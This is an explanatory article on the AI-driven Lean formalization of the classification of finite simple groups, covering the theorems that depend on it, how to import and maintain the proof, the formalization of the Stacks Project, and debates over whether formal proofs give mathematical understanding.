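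In A₅, 2,280 of the 3,600 ordered pairs of elements, or 63%, generate the group. Cook (2026), in *Two generators suffice*, adds that for non-abelian finite simple groups the proportion approaches 100% as the groups get larger. He cites a 1990 paper by William Kantor and Alexander Lubotzky and notes that the list of finite simple groups was complete by then but its proof was not. Anyone who applied the classification between 1983 and 2004 also relied on an incomplete proof, because the quasithin case was still missing.

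### Other theorems that depend on the list

**The Schreier conjecture** states that the outer automorphism group of every finite simple group G is solvable. This group is the quotient of the automorphism group of G by the automorphisms that are conjugation by an element of G. Every known proof uses the classification. For a cyclic group of order p, the outer automorphism group has p − 1 elements, all of which commute. It has two elements for Aₙ, except that A₆ has four, and one or two for a sporadic group. For groups of Lie type, it consists of a few solvable layers, such as the automorphisms that come from the field. Type D₄ has the most complicated outer automorphisms, which form the solvable group S₄ in the case of D₄(3).

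**Doubly transitive groups** are groups of permutations that can take any two points to any other two, in order. William Burnside proved that the smallest nontrivial normal subgroup of such a group is either simple and non-abelian or made up of commuting elements of the same prime order. In the simple case, the classification supplies the candidates, and mathematicians must then find how each can act. The other case leads to groups of matrices, which again require the classification. Apart from symmetric and alternating groups, the only groups on the resulting list that can take any four points to any other four, in order, are M₁₁, M₁₂, M₂₃ and M₂₄.

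The list of doubly transitive groups also has uses outside group theory. Michael Fried studied polynomials f and g with complex coefficients that are not compositions of polynomials of lower degree. Unless g(x) = f(ax + b) for some a and b, the expression f(x) − g(y) can factor only if both degrees are 7, 11, 13, 15, 21 or 31. Proofs from the Blog notes that each of these degrees occurs.

**The Frobenius conjecture** is that if n divides the order of a group and exactly n elements satisfy xⁿ = 1, then these elements form a subgroup. In A₄, for example, exactly four elements satisfy x⁴ = 1, and they form V₄. According to Proofs from the Blog, every known proof of the conjecture uses the classification.

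### From an assumption to a theorem

The formalization matters more to people who write formal proofs than to group theorists, few of whom doubted these results before October 2026. Until then, anyone who wanted to prove the Schreier conjecture in Lean had to assume the classification.

A short example shows how that works. `SmallSimpleGroups` is the statement about groups with fewer than 1,000 elements from the discussion of the formal statement, and here it appears as a hypothesis:

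```lean
theorem two_generators (list : SmallSimpleGroups)
    (G : Type) [Group G] [Finite G] [IsSimpleGroup G]
    (h : Nat.card G < 1000) :
    ∃ a b : G, Subgroup.closure {a, b} = ⊤ := by
  sorry
```

If the list is right, then every simple group of order below 1,000 has two elements that generate it. Replacing the `sorry` with a proof takes six cases, one for each entry on the list. If someone later proves `SmallSimpleGroups` as a theorem named `small_list`, then `two_generators small_list` gives the same result without the assumption, and the six cases don't have to change.

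The same method works for the full classification. 机器之心 reports the project's claim that its final theorem contains no `sorry` and depends only on the standard axioms. Using it to prove another theorem would therefore add no axioms beyond the standard ones.

Other large theorems are still assumed in Lean rather than proved. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has formalized, includes a ledger of "megatheorems" that the papers cite. Google DeepMind cautions that people still need to verify their formulations. Proving a megatheorem in Lean could remove an assumption from several papers at once, provided the proved statement matches the one the papers assume.

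Axiom's proof comes with an interactive map of its dependencies. 机器之心 considers this an important change because citing the classification used to mean relying on hundreds of articles, and researchers can now trace which definitions, conditions and steps a result uses. Tracing these could show that a theorem that cites the whole classification needs only one part of it.

Applications would also help to check Tau Ceti's definitions of the families of Lie type, which Axiom's proof does the least to confirm. A proof of the Schreier conjecture would have to determine the outer automorphisms of every group that a definition allows, so it would probably fail for any groups that a loose definition wrongly included.

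No later theorem built on Axiom's proof seems to have been announced by early December 2026, only six weeks after the proof appeared. Most applications need more than the list of groups. They also use generators, automorphisms or permutation actions for each group, which the theorem's statement does not include. Höhn designed his atlas partly to meet this need. Its models keep the groups' natural actions and the stabilizers (the subgroups that fix a given point), which are needed to study doubly transitive groups. Axiom's code must also contain many such facts.

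### Importing and maintaining the proof

A file that imports Axiom's final theorem depends on the compiled 43.1-million-line proof, which most users will not want to build on their own computers. They can instead import the theorem's statement from Tau Ceti and assume it as a hypothesis in their own theorem, as `two_generators` does. A small file at the end then combines their theorem with Axiom's proof, and only that file needs a large machine.

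Precompiled files would also help. Lean's newer module system lets a file import another file's statements without loading its proofs, if both files use that system. Someone still has to store and distribute the compiled proof for each version of Lean in use.

Versions matter because a proof that compiles today may not compile next year. In a review of a book about Lean's history, Computational Complexity (2026) says that early versions were not backward compatible, so the libraries needed constant updating. Lean is more stable now, but Mathlib changes every day. If Mathlib's maintainers rename a lemma that Axiom's proof uses in 10,000 places, someone has to fix every use.

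Tau Ceti handles this automatically. Every hour, a program looks for a recent version of Mathlib that builds correctly and proposes an update, and AI workers repair whatever breaks. The project tells its users to depend only on tagged versions, because it does not audit the others for security. If Axiom left its proof fixed at one set of versions, the proof would remain valid, but a new project that needed both the classification and next year's Mathlib could not simply import it. Keeping the proof current takes agents, computing time and someone to pay for them.

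A proof like Axiom's seems to fit better in Lean Pool, an archive of independent formalization projects, than in Tau Ceti, even though Tau Ceti already has the update system. Tau Ceti's maintainers point to Lean Pool as a complement to their own library. Tau Ceti normally limits each contribution to 3,000 added lines, so moving the whole proof there would take more than 14,000 contributions. Its reviewers would also ask whether the lemmas are general enough to reuse, and many probably are not. For example, an agent that needs generators for A₁₁ may prove only that two particular permutations of eleven points generate it, while a library needs the theorem for every n. The specific lemma is quicker to prove and enough for the agent's goal, so the agent has little reason to prove the general one.

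The most useful parts of the formalization could still be moved into Mathlib. The Feit–Thompson theorem, Bender's theorem and the automorphisms of the simple groups would all be worth rewriting in general form. Testa attributes the success of AI proof agents partly to Mathlib's carefully curated code. If he is right, cleaning up the foundational code for the classification would also help the next team of agents.

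### The Stacks Project as a library

Axiom built its next large formalization, of the Stacks Project, for reuse from the start. The Stacks Project is the reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong began in 2005. In its post of 4 November 2026, Axiom says that the classification is organized around one theorem, whereas the Stacks Project is valuable for the thousands of definitions, constructions and lemmas that later proofs can use. Researchers and AI agents can import the formalized versions directly.

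The need for formalized background is greater in algebraic geometry, where a new proof may rely on a long chain of earlier results about schemes, sheaves and cohomology. Until November, much of this material had not been formalized. Mathematicians who use the classification, by contrast, mostly need its final statement and some facts about particular groups.

Unlike the articles on the classification, the Stacks Project is a single text that already divided its subject into parts that fit together. It has explicit assumptions, a proof for every theorem, and a permanent four-character tag for each result. Axiom kept the tags, so a reader can go from a Lean declaration to the passage it formalizes.

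Axiom calls the result the largest integrated, reusable library of formalized mathematics ever built. Its size is easy to measure, but we will only learn how reusable it is when other people use it. A correct definition can still be awkward to work with, and the people who wrote it may not notice until someone else tries it.

### Certainty, expertise and understanding

In 2015 Ronald Solomon, then 66, said he knew of no one who had read the whole proof. He, Richard Lyons, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith were possibly the only people who understood it, and the other three were older than he was. Smith worried that they might die, retire or forget the ideas before writing them down. Few younger mathematicians wanted to spend years on a theorem that already had a proof. Jonathan Alperin, who contributed to the classification from the 1960s on, died in 2025.

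The formalization removes part of this danger. The proof no longer depends on anyone remembering which condition an author left out in 1975, and a computer can recheck it after all the original authors are gone. Axiom has also promised to publish its long list of errata in consultation with several of the experts, so the project would correct the articles as well as replace them.

Supporters of formalization value this kind of reliability for its own sake. Hales, writing during Axiom's run, said he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization." The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a bottleneck in which no researcher can personally verify every result that new work needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. The classification is an extreme case because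 a great many papers cite it but very few of their authors could check it.

The main objection is that mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true. Tau Ceti's description quotes William Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Its maintainers accept the point and leave curation, clarity and understanding to people and to libraries such as Mathlib. Inna Capdeboscq, who joined the second-generation project as a younger mathematician, said something similar about the classification in 2015, that the list is just a bunch of symbols unless we know what every object on it is.

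In Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), Filippo Nuccio, a maintainer of Mathlib, defends formalization on these grounds. One can rarely copy published definitions and proofs directly into Lean. They may have the wrong level of generality, or long computations may hide the main idea. Someone who formalizes them by hand has to work out a better form, and the code then records what that person understood. Nuccio thinks this has very little to do with AI. His argument gives little support to a proof that agents wrote in 24 days, because nobody had to think through most of its 43.1 million lines, although Axiom's mathematicians had to think hard about the blueprint and the Unbalanced Group Theorem.

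One good reply to the objection is that the original proof did not provide much understanding either, at least to people outside a small circle. Remmert and Waldecker distinguish that proof, which was hard to understand as a whole, from proofs that rely on computers, which individual mathematicians may be unable to verify in detail. Axiom's proof is all in one place but far too long to read. Another good reply is that the articles containing the original proof are still available, so nobody has lost anything by gaining the Lean version.

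The other reply is that a formal proof can be a starting point for explanation. In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Stan Letovsky (2026) responds to complaints that OpenAI's recent proofs provide no insight. He wrote his doctoral thesis in the 1980s on what it means to understand a computer program, partly by analysing what programmers said aloud while they maintained software. Because Lean proofs are a kind of program, he hopes some lessons about understanding software will carry over to mathematics. Programmers do learn to work with systems that no one has read in full, but they can usually run the system and watch what it does, which is harder to do with a proof.

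The more serious risk is that fewer students will learn how the proof works. Solomon complained in 2015 that most people treated the classification as a black box. The Lean theorem makes that black box very reliable, so a student can no longer justify spending several years on the old articles by saying that somebody must check the proof.

Few group theorists have published reactions to the finished formalization. None of the four experts from 2015 seems to have published one by early December 2026. The best-known response so far is Kevin Buzzard's on Xena, but he is a number theorist, and he writes there about correctness rather than what group theorists can learn from the proof.

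### The second-generation authors

The second-generation proof was meant both to check the first and to give people a proof they could read. Axiom's code does not provide a readable proof. The University of Warwick still describes Capdeboscq's work with the group as a "monumental effort" to produce a unified proof.

*The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* therefore still needs its remaining volumes, and it can't shorten them by citing the Lean theorem. Doing so would be logically valid, since the classification implies that no unknown simple group exists and so settles every remaining case at once, but the books would then no longer contain a proof. Axiom's intermediate theorems could help more, although those that assume characteristic 2 type are too narrow.

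Agents could also formalize the new volumes. This should be easier than formalizing the original literature, and it would expose mistakes while the authors are still available to correct them. The background results the series takes from elsewhere would need formal proofs too, but Axiom's code should already contain many of them. A Lean version that follows the books closely would let a student puzzled by a step look up every detail.

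Computers have contributed least to the question of whether the classification has a better explanation. The known proofs reach the total of 26 sporadic groups by working through cases, and none gives a simple reason for it. Solomon said in 2015 that he and others still hoped for a deeper understanding, perhaps from someone with ideas that nobody in his generation had thought of.
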